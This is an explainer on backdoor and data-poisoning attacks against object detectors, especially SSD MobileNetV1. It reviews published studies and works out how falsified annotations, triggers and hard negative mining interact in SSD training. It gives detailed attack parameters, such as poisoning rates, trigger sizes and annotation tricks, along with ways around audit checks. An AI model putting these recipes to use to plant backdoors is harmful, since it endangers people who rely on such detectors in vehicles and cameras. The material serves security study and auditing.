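# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on object detectors such as SSD MobileNetV1

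## How SSD MobileNetV1 detects objects and what a backdoor changes

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class ("person", "stop sign") and a confidence between 0 and 1. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has hidden in the detector. The detector works normally until a chosen pattern or object, called the trigger, comes into view. It then misses an object, gives it the wrong class or reports one that is not there. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering some of the images or annotations from which the network learns. A backdoored detector scores well on ordinary test images, so a buyer cannot use a good test score to rule out a backdoor.

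SSD MobileNetV1 is a small, fast and widely copied detector that combines two designs. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) describes the detection scheme, which is single-shot, meaning that it predicts classes and boxes in one pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the backbone, which turns pixels into features and was designed for phones and other weak hardware. Huang, Rathod and colleagues (2016), in *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors*, had already put SSD, Faster R-CNN and a third scheme into one code base at Google, which made it easy to swap backbones.

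SSD MobileNetV1 is old by 2026 standards, but it is still available. Voxel51's dataset tool FiftyOne includes it in its model collection as *ssd-mobilenet-v1-coco-tf*, tagged "legacy" and intended for phones and edge processors. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running networks on its chips, also has a page for it, *ssd_mobilenet_v1_coco*. A 2026 survey, *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning*, still describes SSD detectors in general as well suited to autonomous vehicles, surveillance, robotics and mobile devices. The FiftyOne and OpenVINO listings don't show how many cameras run the model.

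### From image to boxes

SSD MobileNetV1 first resizes each frame to 300 × 300 pixels, whatever its original shape. In a 1920 × 1080 frame from a street camera, a sticker of 40 × 40 pixels shrinks to about 6 × 11, so much less of a small trigger reaches the network than a person looking at the footage would expect.

The small image then passes through MobileNetV1. An ordinary convolution slides filters over a feature map (a grid of cells, each holding many numbers, or channels, that describe one part of the image), and every filter combines all the channels at once. With D × D filters, M input channels, N output channels and a map of F × F cells, this takes D²·M·N·F² multiplications. MobileNetV1 uses two steps instead. A depthwise convolution applies one filter to each channel separately, which takes D²·M·F² multiplications, and a 1 × 1 "pointwise" convolution then mixes the channels, which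 takes M·N·F². Together, the two steps take a fraction 1/N + 1/D² of the original multiplications. For 3 × 3 filters and 512 output channels, this fraction is 0.113, or roughly a ninth. Howard and colleagues report a matching reduction for one such layer, from 462 million multiply-adds to 52.3 million.

SSD needs far less computation with MobileNet than with the larger VGG network, but it is less accurate. The MobileNets paper reports that SSD at 300 × 300 reached a mean average precision (mAP, the standard accuracy score for detectors, averaged over classes) of 19.3% with MobileNet and 21.1% with VGG on the COCO dataset of everyday scenes. The MobileNet version needed 1.2 billion multiply-adds instead of 34.9 billion, and 6.8 million parameters instead of 33.1 million. OpenVINO reports 23.3% for the TensorFlow version, which has the same number of parameters, presumably because the training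 runs or the test images differed. Comparing a suspect copy's mAP with a published figure is a weak check, because figures for clean copies of this model already differ by four points.

The feature maps get coarser as the image moves through the backbone. In MobileNetV1's 512-channel maps, each cell corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels of the resized image, and at the end of the backbone each cell corresponds to 32 × 32. For a 300 × 300 image, these maps have 19 × 19 and 10 × 10 cells. SSD adds layers that shrink the map to 5 × 5, 3 × 3, 2 × 2 and finally a single cell. It uses the finer maps to detect small objects and the coarser ones to detect large objects.

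Every cell of these six maps carries a few default boxes, fixed reference rectangles of different shapes. The network never draws a box from nothing. For each default box it computes a score per class and four numbers that shift and stretch the rectangle to fit the object. NVIDIA's *gridAnchorPlugin*, the documentation of a component that generates these boxes for SSD, gives three per cell on the first map and six on the others: five aspect ratios (1, 2, ½, 3 and ⅓) plus one extra square. The total follows by multiplication:

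19²×3 + 10²×6 + 5²×6 + 3²×6 + 2²×6 + 1×6 = 1,917

TensorFlow's own settings fit this. *config for object detection* (lan2720, 2018), posted on GitHub, is a copy of the model's configuration file modified to detect only one class (hands, judging by the file names). It specifies six feature maps, the same five aspect ratios, and box scales from 0.2 to 0.95 of the image side, or 60 to 285 pixels. The file does not give the total number of boxes, but a developer who exported the model found encodings for 1,917 boxes in its output, according to a question reposted by Lightrun.

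The original SSD300, which Liu and colleagues built on the VGG-16 network, has 8,732 default boxes. This is more than the MobileNet version has, mostly because of one high-resolution feature map that the MobileNet version lacks.

| Feature map | Boxes in SSD MobileNetV1 | Boxes in SSD300 on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 × 38 | none | 5,776 (4 per cell) |
| 19 × 19 | 1,083 (3 per cell) | 2,166 (6 per cell) |
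| 10 × 10 | 600 (6 per cell) | 600 (6 per cell) |
| 5 × 5 | 150 (6 per cell) | 150 (6 per cell) |
| 3 × 3 | 54 (6 per cell) | 36 (4 per cell) |
| 2 × 2 | 24 (6 per cell) | none |
| 1 × 1 | 6 (6 per cell) | 4 (4 per cell) |
| Total | 1,917 | 8,732 |

The network outputs 1,917 candidate detections for every image, nearly all of them background. Two steps reduce this list. A confidence filter first drops the candidates with low scores. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then takes the most confident box of a class, deletes the others of that class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Liu and colleagues filtered at a confidence of 0.01, deleted boxes above an IoU of 0.45 and kept at most 200 detections. In lan2720's file, the filter is 0.00000001, which lets practically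 everything through, the NMS threshold is 0.6, and the limit is 100 detections. Another user, vlschmidt (2019), set the filter at 0.3 for a slimmer version of the same model. These settings can affect a test for a backdoor. If an object's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2, a filter at 0.3 removes it from the output, while the stock setting of 0.00000001 will usually still show the weakened detection.

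NMS also makes it harder for an attacker to hide an object than to invent one. Several neighbouring default boxes usually respond to the same object, and NMS normally removes all but the best. To hide the object, a trigger has to push every one of these boxes below the confidence threshold, because otherwise NMS keeps the best of those that remain. One confident box is enough to invent an object. *Phantom* (2026) studies backdoors that exploit the NMS step itself.

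### What training rewards

A poisoned annotation acts on the detector only through the training procedure, and in SSD that procedure has some peculiarities. It starts by matching. Each annotated object goes to the default box that overlaps it best, and also to every other default box with an IoU above 0.5. The matched boxes are the positives, which should report the object. All remaining default boxes are negatives and should report background. Liu and colleagues then minimise

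L = (L_conf + α·L_loc) / N

where N is the number of positives and α is 1. The confidence loss L_conf penalises a positive for a low score on its annotated class and a negative for a low score on "background". The localisation loss L_loc applies to positives alone. It compares the four predicted corrections with the ones that would have produced the annotated rectangle: the shift of the centre, in units of the default box's width and height, and the logarithm of the change in width and height. The penalty (called smooth L1) grows with the square of small errors and linearly for large ones, so that a few wild boxes do not dominate.

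In the SSD paper, Liu and colleagues used a softmax, which forces the scores of all classes and background to add up to 1. According to the file that lan2720 posted, TensorFlow's version uses a sigmoid, which scores each class on its own. This matters for backdoors because a detector with a softmax can stop detecting a person only by moving the probability to another class or to background, while one with sigmoids can lower all the class scores together.

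Negatives far outnumber positives and would dominate the loss without a correction. SSD therefore uses hard negative mining, which sorts the negatives by confidence loss and keeps only those with the highest loss, at most three for each positive. For example, if an image shows one dog and four default boxes match it, training uses those four boxes and twelve negatives, and ignores the other 1,901 boxes.

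Suppose an attacker deletes a dog's annotation from a training image but leaves the other objects' annotations in place. The default boxes over the dog become negatives. A detector that already recognises dogs gives these boxes high dog scores, so their loss as negatives is very high. The mining step, which is meant to speed up training, therefore selects them and concentrates training on the falsified region. If the attacker deletes annotations only where a trigger is present, the network can reduce its loss by learning that the trigger means background.

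This effect has a limit. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the loss is zero when an image has no positives, so an image whose only annotation has been removed contributes nothing to training. The configuration that lan2720 posted behaves the same way, since it allows three negatives per positive and sets no minimum. By contrast, TensorFlow's file for a pet detector on the same architecture, quoted in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Equivalent of min_negatives_per_image*, requires at least three negatives per image. vlschmidt replaced the mining with focal loss, which uses every box but gives little weight to those the network already gets right. All three configurations are for SSD MobileNetV1, but the same poisoned image would affect them differently, so a claim that SSD MobileNetV1 is vulnerable to an attack at a given rate is incomplete without the training configuration.

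Both TensorFlow configurations flip images at random and train on random crops, as Liu and colleagues did. A crop can remove the trigger but leave the falsified annotation, or keep the trigger but remove the object it belongs to. This augmentation therefore makes the trigger more varied in training, and sometimes less consistent, than the one the attacker inserted.

### What counts as a backdoor

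The idea of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examines the risks of paying somebody else to train a network or downloading a trained one. The attacker's network must reach the accuracy the user expects on validation images the attacker has never seen. On any input that contains the trigger, its output must also differ from that of an honestly trained network, either by favouring a class the attacker has chosen or just by being wrong.

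Their first experiments used handwritten digits. They added copies of training images with a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in one corner, and gave these copies false labels. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a variant that turned every digit into the next one up, a poisoning rate (the share of training images that are altered) of 10% was enough. For detectors, this rate can overstate how much the attacker changed, because one image may hold a dozen objects. If the attacker alters one object per image, a 10% poisoning rate can mean that only about 1% of the objects were altered.

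Gu and colleagues' second experiment used an object detector, Faster R-CNN, trained on 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3% for the square, 87.1% for the bomb and 90.2% for the flower, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

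They conclude that such networks pass validation, which is true of average accuracy. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who compared each class with a cleanly trained baseline would have had reason to look closer. The user in their scenario has no such baseline, having outsourced the training, but could easily ask for accuracy per class.

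*BadDet* (2022) later expanded the possible effects of a backdoor on a detector to the four that are now standard: making an object disappear, generating one that is not there, changing the class of one object, and changing the class of all objects in the image.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that fools a detector nobody has tampered with. A patch attacker needs no role in making the model but has to search for a pattern that the finished network misreads. Gu and colleagues regard such inputs as bugs in benign networks. A backdoor attacker can choose any pattern, such as a yellow note, and train the network to respond to it. A perfect record of where the data and weights came from therefore does not protect a detector against patches. Finding a pattern that breaks a detector also does not prove that anyone planted it, which is a problem for tests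 that look for backdoors by searching for such patterns.

Poisoning that only lowers accuracy can be harmful, but unlike a backdoor, it shows up in ordinary testing on a validation set. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a network misclassify a target class 99% of the time, with no trigger needed.

### What the attacker can reach

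The part of the process an attacker controls determines how a backdoor gets in and what evidence it leaves. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) identifies third-party training data, training platforms and model APIs as the sources of risk. For a model that people mostly download and retrain, it is useful to distinguish three levels of access.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker can tamper only with the training data. The victim collects images from the web or buys annotations, then trains with clean code and their own settings. The attacker cannot adjust the loss or check whether the model learned the backdoor. The victim has all the evidence, because every poisoned image is in the training set.

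Papers disagree on how much an attacker can do from there. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) poisoned 10% of the training images for YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, and reports that up to 97.61% of disappearance attacks succeeded on digitally altered test images. *BadDet+* (2026) argues that data poisoning alone is insufficient, because earlier attacks fail under realistic training and evaluation even at a substantially higher poisoning rate. Both results can be right, because it is easier for an attack to succeed when the trigger is pasted into a test image than when it has to work under realistic conditions. If *BadDet+* is right, a victim who trains in-house on partly untrusted data is safer than the highest reported success rates suggest.

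At the second level, the attacker controls the training itself, as when a contractor or cloud service delivers the finished weights. Gu and colleagues assume this attacker can poison the data, change the learning rate or batch size, and do anything else that keeps the agreed architecture and accuracy. *BadDet+* also requires this control because it adds a penalty term to the training objective. The victim may never see a poisoned image and has only the model to examine.

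At the third level, the attacker starts from a finished model file. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, which adjusts the weights directly, and cites an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and inserts a separately trained malicious module. Unlike edited weights, the module changes the network's structure, so a comparison with the published architecture should expose it. *BadNets* contains an early example of weight editing. Its American traffic-sign network kept part of its backdoor when the researchers retrained the last layers on Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. After they multiplied the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20 and retrained again, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones.

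Many people and companies have copied, converted or redistributed SSD MobileNetV1, so the third level matters in practice. A Zenodo archive, *TF/TFLite SSD-MobileNet models (used in MLPerf Inference)* (2019), contains a copy of the TensorFlow file and a phone version that a third party, dividiti, converted from it. The chip maker Kalray redistributes the model used in MLPerf, a suite of speed tests, in a form suited to its own processors. On Hugging Face, *SSD-MobilenetV1* comes with a script for another runtime. The hand detector that lan2720 configured starts from a downloaded checkpoint with the date January 2018 in its name. There is no sign that anyone tampered with any of these files, but at each step users rely on whoever handled the file before, and few check it.

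The Zenodo archive publishes checksums, so a user of the stock COCO model can confirm that a copy matches the one uploaded in 2019. The checksums can't reveal tampering before the upload. They also can't verify a retrained version such as the hand detector, because retraining legitimately changes the weights.

### The evidence on this model

No attack or defence study centred on SSD MobileNetV1 appears to exist, but researchers have studied related detectors. *BadNets* used Faster R-CNN. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, part of a software suite for testing defences, runs the *BadDet* attacks on YOLOv3, and *DETOUR* (2026) demonstrates its attack on DETR, a transformer-based detector. The closest relative with published backdoor results is SSD300 on VGG-16. The American TrojAI programme trained this and other models with and without backdoors so that others could test backdoor-detection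 methods on them. Some experiments instead use FCOS, a single-shot detector without default boxes.

SSD300 is the best substitute for SSD MobileNetV1 because it also uses default boxes, with the same matching rule and hard negative mining. But it has nearly five times as many parameters, and two thirds of its default boxes lie on a 38 × 38 map that SSD MobileNetV1 lacks, so results on small objects and small triggers are the least likely to carry over. The YOLO models also predict in one pass, but they use different rules to match and weight their boxes. Faster R-CNN classifies each region in a second stage, where a backdoor can form.

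A network of 6.8 million parameters is probably large enough to hold a backdoor alongside its proper task. The digit classifier in *BadNets* had fewer than 300,000 weights and learned its trigger almost perfectly. But digits are a far easier task than COCO, and a detector with little spare capacity might lose more clean accuracy when it learns a backdoor. Whether it does is an open question. Answering it would take only two training runs of a small model with the stock TensorFlow configuration, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, and a class-by-class comparison of the results.

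## Planting a trigger by changing images and labels together

The most direct way to poison a detector's training data is to paste the trigger into some images and falsify the annotations of those same images. *BadDet*, by Shih-Han Chan and colleagues, presents four versions of this attack. In its scenario, the attacker publishes a dataset in which a small part of the images and annotations has been falsified, and has no access to the training that follows. Armory classes all four as "dirty-label" attacks. Anyone who compares an altered image with its annotation can see that the two disagree.

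### Blending the trigger into an image

Chan and colleagues mix the trigger into the photo pixel by pixel:

x_poisoned = α · x_trigger + (1 − α) · x

Here x is the clean image, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the trigger covers it. At 1 the trigger replaces the pixels beneath it, and at 0 the image is unchanged. The main experiments use a small chessboard pattern with α = 0.5. On a grey surface with a brightness of 120 out of 255, a black square becomes 60 and a white one 188. With α = 0.1 the values are 108 and 134, so a person scanning thousands of photos would probably miss the pattern.

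In the formal description, the attacker adds the altered images to the complete clean set, so the training data can contain both an original and its altered copy. If the attacker replaces the originals instead, a duplicate search will find no such pairs.

### Four ways to falsify the annotations

The attacker first picks a target class, which is "person" in the main experiments.

In the generation attack, the attacker places the trigger at a random position in the image and adds an annotation for a nonexistent person, a box of 30 × 60 pixels centred on the trigger. The true annotations stay unchanged. In regional misclassification, the attacker puts a trigger on the top-left corner of every object that is not a person and changes that object's class to "person", but keeps its box. In global misclassification, the attacker puts one trigger in the top-left corner of the image and changes the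 class of every object to "person". In the disappearance attack, the attacker puts a trigger on the top-left corner of each person's box and deletes the annotations of all the people, but keeps those of the other objects.

Chan and colleagues tested the four attacks on Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone and on YOLOv3 with an input of 416 pixels. They used two photo datasets, PASCAL VOC with 20 object classes and COCO with 80, and counted boxes with confidence and IoU both above 0.5. For generation, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggers on which the detector reports a person; for misclassification, the share of non-person objects it labels as people; and for disappearance, the share of people it no longer detects.

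| Attack | Poisoning rate | Trigger (pixels) | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 9 × 9 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 29 × 29 | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 49 × 49 | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Disappearance | 20% | 29 × 29 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

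The poisoning rate and trigger size vary between attacks, and disappearance used a larger version of VOC than the others, so the rows are not a controlled comparison. Generation still has the highest success rate, despite having the lowest poisoning rate and by far the smallest trigger. According to the paper's text, global misclassification always succeeds less often than regional misclassification when the model and dataset are the same, but both success rates are listed as 75.7% for YOLOv3 on VOC. The average precision for the target class on triggered images differs widely between the two attacked models (70.5% and 53.0%), so the second 75.7% may be a copying error.

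On clean images, the backdoored detectors' mAP was less than 10% lower than that of clean detectors, but the loss varied by attack. YOLOv3 on VOC 2007 had a clean mAP of 78.7% after generation poisoning, 74.8% after regional misclassification and 73.2% after global misclassification. The lower scores after misclassification poisoning are to be expected, since almost a third of the training images carry wrong classes. A buyer with a trustworthy baseline for the same model and data might notice a gap of five points, but would not notice the generation backdoor that way.

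An attack that makes objects of one class disappear can have little effect on mAP, because mAP averages over all classes. When Chan and colleagues scored triggered images against the true annotations, Faster R-CNN's average precision for people on VOC was 27.1%, down from 76.6% on clean images, while its mAP over all 20 classes fell only from 76.7% to 74.5%.

These success rates come from digitally pasted triggers, and *BadDet+* later found failures in such attacks even at much higher poisoning rates.

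### Why inventing an object is easiest

For generation, the network only has to memorise that the chessboard means "person", whatever else is in the image. The generated persons had an average confidence above 0.95 in every experiment, so raising the confidence threshold would not remove them.

For a person to disappear, the network must recognise the person and the trigger together, and the trigger must lower the confidence of every box that responds to the person. To check that the chessboard does not simply cover the person up, Chan and colleagues tested the same triggers on clean detectors, where fewer than 5% of people vanished. In the backdoored detectors, the vanished people kept an average confidence below 0.22, compared with above 0.75 without a trigger, and more than 80% of them were below 0.15. The raw output can therefore still contain a low-confidence box where the person stands,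 but someone who sees only the detections above 0.5 will miss it.

In a misclassification attack, which lies in between, the detector should still find the object in the right place but report another class. Chan and colleagues attribute the lower success of regional misclassification on COCO to the dataset's many small objects, which the detector fails to find with or without a trigger. Their formula counts those objects as failed attacks, so the 62.8% and 59.4% in the table understate how often the trigger changes the class of an object that the detector does find. Armory's version for YOLOv3 instead drops boxes too small to contain the trigger, along with images left with no boxes, so its success rates are not comparable with the original ones.

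In global misclassification, the trigger sits in one corner of the image and the object may sit in the opposite one, so information about the trigger has to travel across the feature maps. The larger trigger did not make up for this distance.

### Poisoning rate, trigger size and rare classes

Chan and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on Faster R-CNN and VOC. The poisoning rate strongly affected all four attacks. A larger trigger improved the generation and disappearance attacks, while regional misclassification still worked fairly well with a trigger of 5 × 5 pixels. Opacity made little difference to generation and misclassification, for which α = 0.1 was enough. Replacing the chessboard trigger with a picture of a Pokéball, a sun or a watermelon had almost no effect.

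The trigger's position also mattered little. When triggers were placed at random inside the object's box, in both training and testing, regional misclassification succeeded in 88.3% of cases, compared with 88.2% for the top-left corner, and disappearance in 67.8%, compared with 67.3%. Global misclassification fell slightly, from 61.5% to 58.9%, when the trigger was placed at random in the image. An auditor who relied on the published method and checked only the corners of boxes would miss these variants.

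The experiment on rare classes is harder to interpret. With "sheep" as the target class, generation reached 98.7%, regional misclassification 85.2% and global misclassification 69.4%, all close to or above the results for "person". Disappearance reached only 37.2%, compared with 67.3% for "person", which Chan and colleagues attribute to the small number of sheep available for poisoning. But the poisoning rate for this attack was also lower, at 1% instead of 20%, presumably because too few images contain sheep to allow more. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the lower rate from the effect of having few sheep.

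Disappearance attacks can also work on rare classes. With 1% of the images altered, the detector missed more than a third of the sheep carrying the trigger, compared with 4.7% for a clean model. A low rate of altered images overall can be a high rate within a rare class. If sheep appeared in 2% of a dataset's images, an attacker who altered 1% of all images could alter half of the images with sheep. Sampling by class therefore makes an audit of the training data more likely to reveal the attack, since a random sample of 100 images would contain only one altered image on average.

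### Hiding objects of any class

In *BadDet*, each disappearance backdoor hides objects of only one class. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to miss any object that carries the trigger, whatever its class. Their trigger is a white patch at the centre of the object, a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the object's bounding box, so it covers 1% of the box. They altered 5% of the training data. For each altered object, they kept the class and centre of the annotation but set the width and height of the box to zero.

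They trained Faster R-CNN, Sparse R-CNN and the single-shot detector TOOD on COCO. To separate the backdoor's effect from that of the patch itself, they also ran clean versions of each detector on the triggered images.

| Detector | Clean model, clean images | Backdoored model, clean images | Clean model, triggered images | Backdoored model, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4% | 36.9% | 35.2% | 10.6% |
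| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| TOOD | 41.7% | 41.1% | 39.2% | 13.5% |

All values are mean average precision (mAP). The backdoor lowered mAP by at most one point on clean images. The patch alone lowered it by two to four points, and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop. mAP is a coarse measure here because it does not show how many objects vanished, but it does show that the effect is not limited to one class.

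Small objects suffered least in relative terms. For TOOD, the backdoor lowered average precision on triggered images by 58% for small objects, 77% for medium-sized ones and 63% for large ones. Small objects were also least affected in the other two detectors. A patch one-tenth as wide as a small object is at most about three pixels wide. The detectors probably had trouble detecting it, but the damage on small objects was still considerable.

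Luo and colleagues tried three other patterns on Faster R-CNN and obtained an mAP of 8.8% to 10.4% on triggered images, so the attack does not depend on the white colour. More poisoned data made the attack stronger and the detector worse on clean images.

They call their attack stealthy because human annotators often forget objects, especially in crowded scenes. That is a fair argument for a missing box, but not for a box of zero width and height, which a one-line check of the annotation file will find. To avoid this check, an attacker has to delete the annotation entirely. Then only someone who looks at the image, or a detector trained on other data, can tell that an object is missing.

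### One trigger for training, another for use

*Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* replaces the usual single trigger with two, one for the training data and one for use in front of the camera, so a person who finds the first would not know to look for the second. A small network generates faint noise that covers the whole image. The attacker adds this noise to some training images and sets all boxes in them to zero size. A second network then generates a visible pattern that differs from the noise but has the same effect on the trained detector.

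At a poisoning rate of 20%, YOLOv5's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 54.7% on clean COCO images to 8.5% with the invisible noise and 16.4% with the visible pattern, which had never appeared in training. The two triggers lowered a clean YOLOv5's mAP by only about two points. For YOLOv7, 3% poisoning was enough for either trigger to lower mAP from 52.9% to 1.6%. At 1% poisoning, the backdoor had little effect. The noise lowered the poisoned YOLOv7's mAP from 53.3% to 47.6%, but it lowered a clean YOLOv7's almost as much, from 54.1% to 49.3%.

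To produce the visible trigger, the attacker must poison the dataset and then train the second network against the victim's finished detector. The paper describes this training as querying an API, but its algorithm adjusts the pattern by following the gradient of the detector's boxes, which an ordinary API does not supply. An attacker without the weights would need a substitute for that gradient. An auditor who removes one known pattern from the data still does not know which patterns the detector responds to.

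### The trigger at SSD's resolution

None of these detectors is an SSD, but SSD's rules are explicit enough to calculate how poisoned data would enter the training of SSD MobileNetV1. The results are derived from the published design, and only a training run could confirm them.

A typical VOC photo measures 500 × 375 pixels. SSD MobileNetV1 resizes it to 300 × 300, which multiplies its width by 0.6 and its height by 0.8. According to Liu and colleagues, Faster R-CNN enlarges images until the shorter side has 600 pixels, which multiplies both dimensions of this photo by 1.6. If the attacker pastes the trigger before resizing, the two networks receive very different patterns.

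| Trigger in the photo | In Faster R-CNN's input | In SSD MobileNetV1's input |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 14 × 14 | 5 × 7 |
| 29 × 29 | 46 × 46 | 17 × 23 |
| 49 × 49 | 78 × 78 | 29 × 39 |

In each case SSD receives less than a fifth of the trigger's pixels that Faster R-CNN receives. A cell of SSD MobileNetV1's finest feature map corresponds to roughly 16 × 16 pixels. The 29-pixel trigger covers slightly more than one cell in width and about one and a half in height. The 9-pixel trigger, which worked so well for generation, fills only about a sixth of a cell. Earlier layers work at a finer resolution and can still pass on information about it, but resizing also blurs a fine chessboard towards grey. The 95% or more that Chan and colleagues measured for this trigger therefore may not hold for SSD MobileNetV1, and a sensible test of this model would include larger triggers.

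The global attack is also limited by how much of the image can affect each prediction. Counting through MobileNetV1's layers shows that each cell of the 19 × 19 map depends on at most 219 × 219 pixels of the input. For a trigger of 29 × 39 pixels in the top-left corner of the image, that area includes part of the trigger for only about a quarter of the cells. Because vlschmidt's configuration uses 1 × 1 prediction filters, the trigger cannot affect predictions from the other cells, whatever the training data contain. A small object at the bottom right, which the detector finds through this map alone, would keep its class. Large objects are more exposed because the detector can find them through coarser maps, whose cells cover more of the image.

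### From a deleted annotation to the loss

Suppose the 500 × 375 photo shows a bicycle and a person, and the person is 100 pixels wide and 225 tall. In SSD's input, the person measures 60 × 180 pixels. If the person's centre falls on the centre of a cell in the 10 × 10 map, six default boxes overlap the person by more than 0.5. Three of them measure 61 × 182 pixels and three measure 74 × 148, with one box of each size in the person's cell and in each of the cells directly above and below. The default boxes of the finer map are too small to reach 0.5, and those of the coarser maps are too large. Suppose also that four other default boxes match the bicycle.

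Suppose a correctly annotated image has ten positive boxes, six of them over a person. Hard negative mining selects at most 30 negatives, three for each positive. If an attacker pastes in a trigger and deletes the person's annotation, the six boxes over the person become background and only four positives remain. Mining can then select at most twelve of the 1,913 background boxes.

It will very likely select those six boxes. If the network already gives each one a person score of 0.9, each has a confidence loss of −ln(1 − 0.9), or 2.30. An ordinary patch of road or wall with a score of 0.01 has a loss of 0.01. The six boxes therefore top the list and take half of the twelve places. If the other places go to easy background, the six account for more than 99% of the loss from negatives. In practice, some neighbouring boxes that overlap the person by a little less than 0.5 will also have high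 person scores and take some of the other places. These neighbours were already background before the attack, and they push the network in the same direction as the six.

The deletion also lowers N, the number of positives by which SSD divides the loss. If the code counts N for each image, N falls from ten to four, and every remaining term weighs two and a half times as much. The effect is smaller if the code counts positives over a whole batch.

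If the trigger is too small for the network to see, the network cannot tell the erased people from the annotated ones in clean images, and its scores settle on a compromise. Let q be the share of person boxes that the attacker has turned into background. For a sigmoid score p, and with equal weights, the expected loss is

−(1 − q) · ln p − q · ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest at p = 1 − q. With q = 0.2, the person score would settle near 0.8, and the detector would go on reporting people at a threshold of 0.5. A failed disappearance attack may thus leave no more than a slight loss of confidence on clean people. At q = 0.5 the compromise lies right at the threshold, and the detector would start to miss people with no trigger in sight. What counts is the share of person boxes, which can be much higher than the share of images.

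If the image had no bicycle, the deleted annotation would have been its only one, and the image would add no loss under the formula of Liu and colleagues. If 400 of 1,000 poisoned images show only people, only 600 contribute to the attack, and the nominal poisoning rate overstates the real one. An auditor cannot assume these images have no effect, however, because the pet-detector configuration sets a minimum of three negatives, so three of the six person boxes would still be used in training.

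With the focal loss in vlschmidt's version, the erased person also dominates the loss from negatives, even in an image with no annotation left. This version skips the mining and multiplies each negative's loss by 0.25 · p². A box over the erased person, with p = 0.9, contributes 0.47, while the roughly 1,900 easy background boxes, at p = 0.01, together contribute less than 0.001.

Random cropping weakens the attack. Chan and colleagues trained only with random flips, so their results do not show this effect. SSD chooses many of its crops by their overlap with annotated objects. Once the attacker removes the person's annotation, these crops are chosen by their overlap with the bicycle, and some leave out the person and the trigger. Other crops keep most of the person but cut off the top-left corner where the trigger was. Training on these crops makes the network miss people in general, which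 weakens the link to the trigger and may lower the clean accuracy for people. Cropping affects the white patch of Luo and colleagues less, since any crop that contains the centre of the object contains at least part of the patch.

### Relabelled, invented and zero-size boxes in SSD

Changing an object's class affects the loss more directly than deleting its box. If the attacker relabels the bicycle as a person, the same four default boxes remain positives and only their target class changes. The attack doesn't depend on hard negative mining, and no image is dropped for lack of annotations. However, cropping can remove a trigger at the bicycle's corner and leave the label "person", because SSD keeps an annotation as long as its centre lies within the crop. This will happen in many of the crops if the image has a single trigger in its corner, as in the global attack.

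The invented person in the generation attack gets little weight in training. Its box of 30 × 60 pixels shrinks to 18 × 48, an area of 864 square pixels. The smallest scale in vlschmidt's configuration is 0.2, or 60 pixels, and SSD's formula gives all default boxes of that scale an area of 3,600 square pixels. The overlap therefore cannot exceed 864/3,600, or 0.24. Even a default box of 30 × 30 pixels would reach only 0.44. Since no box passes the 0.5 threshold, the invented person is matched only to the default box that overlaps it best. In an image with ten other positives, it supplies one positive in eleven. An attacker could increase this share by annotating a larger person around the same trigger. The attack needs only one confident box when the detector is used, so the small weight may slow the learning without preventing it.

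A box of zero size, as in the untargeted attack, causes a problem in SSD training. Its overlap with every default box is zero, but the best-overlap rule still assigns it a match, and vlschmidt's configuration explicitly forces one for each annotation. The network's target is then the logarithm of the ratio of the annotated width to the default box's width, which is minus infinity when the annotated width is zero. An SSD implementation has to discard the annotation beforehand, replace the zero with a small number, or produce a loss that is not finite. Discarding the annotation turns the attack into an ordinary deletion. In the other two cases, the training log should show enormous or invalid localisation losses, and a team that sees them should inspect the annotation file before restarting the run.

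## Planting a trigger by changing only the images or only the labels

Every attack in the previous section leaves images with wrong annotations. A reviewer can find these, and so can a script that runs a trusted detector over the training images. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) argues that an attacker who can edit annotations is entirely implausible, because companies that buy annotations review them and companies that annotate in-house control who can change them. This claim is too strong for a small team that trains on a downloaded dataset without checking it, but those checks explain why an attacker might prefer to leave the annotations alone.

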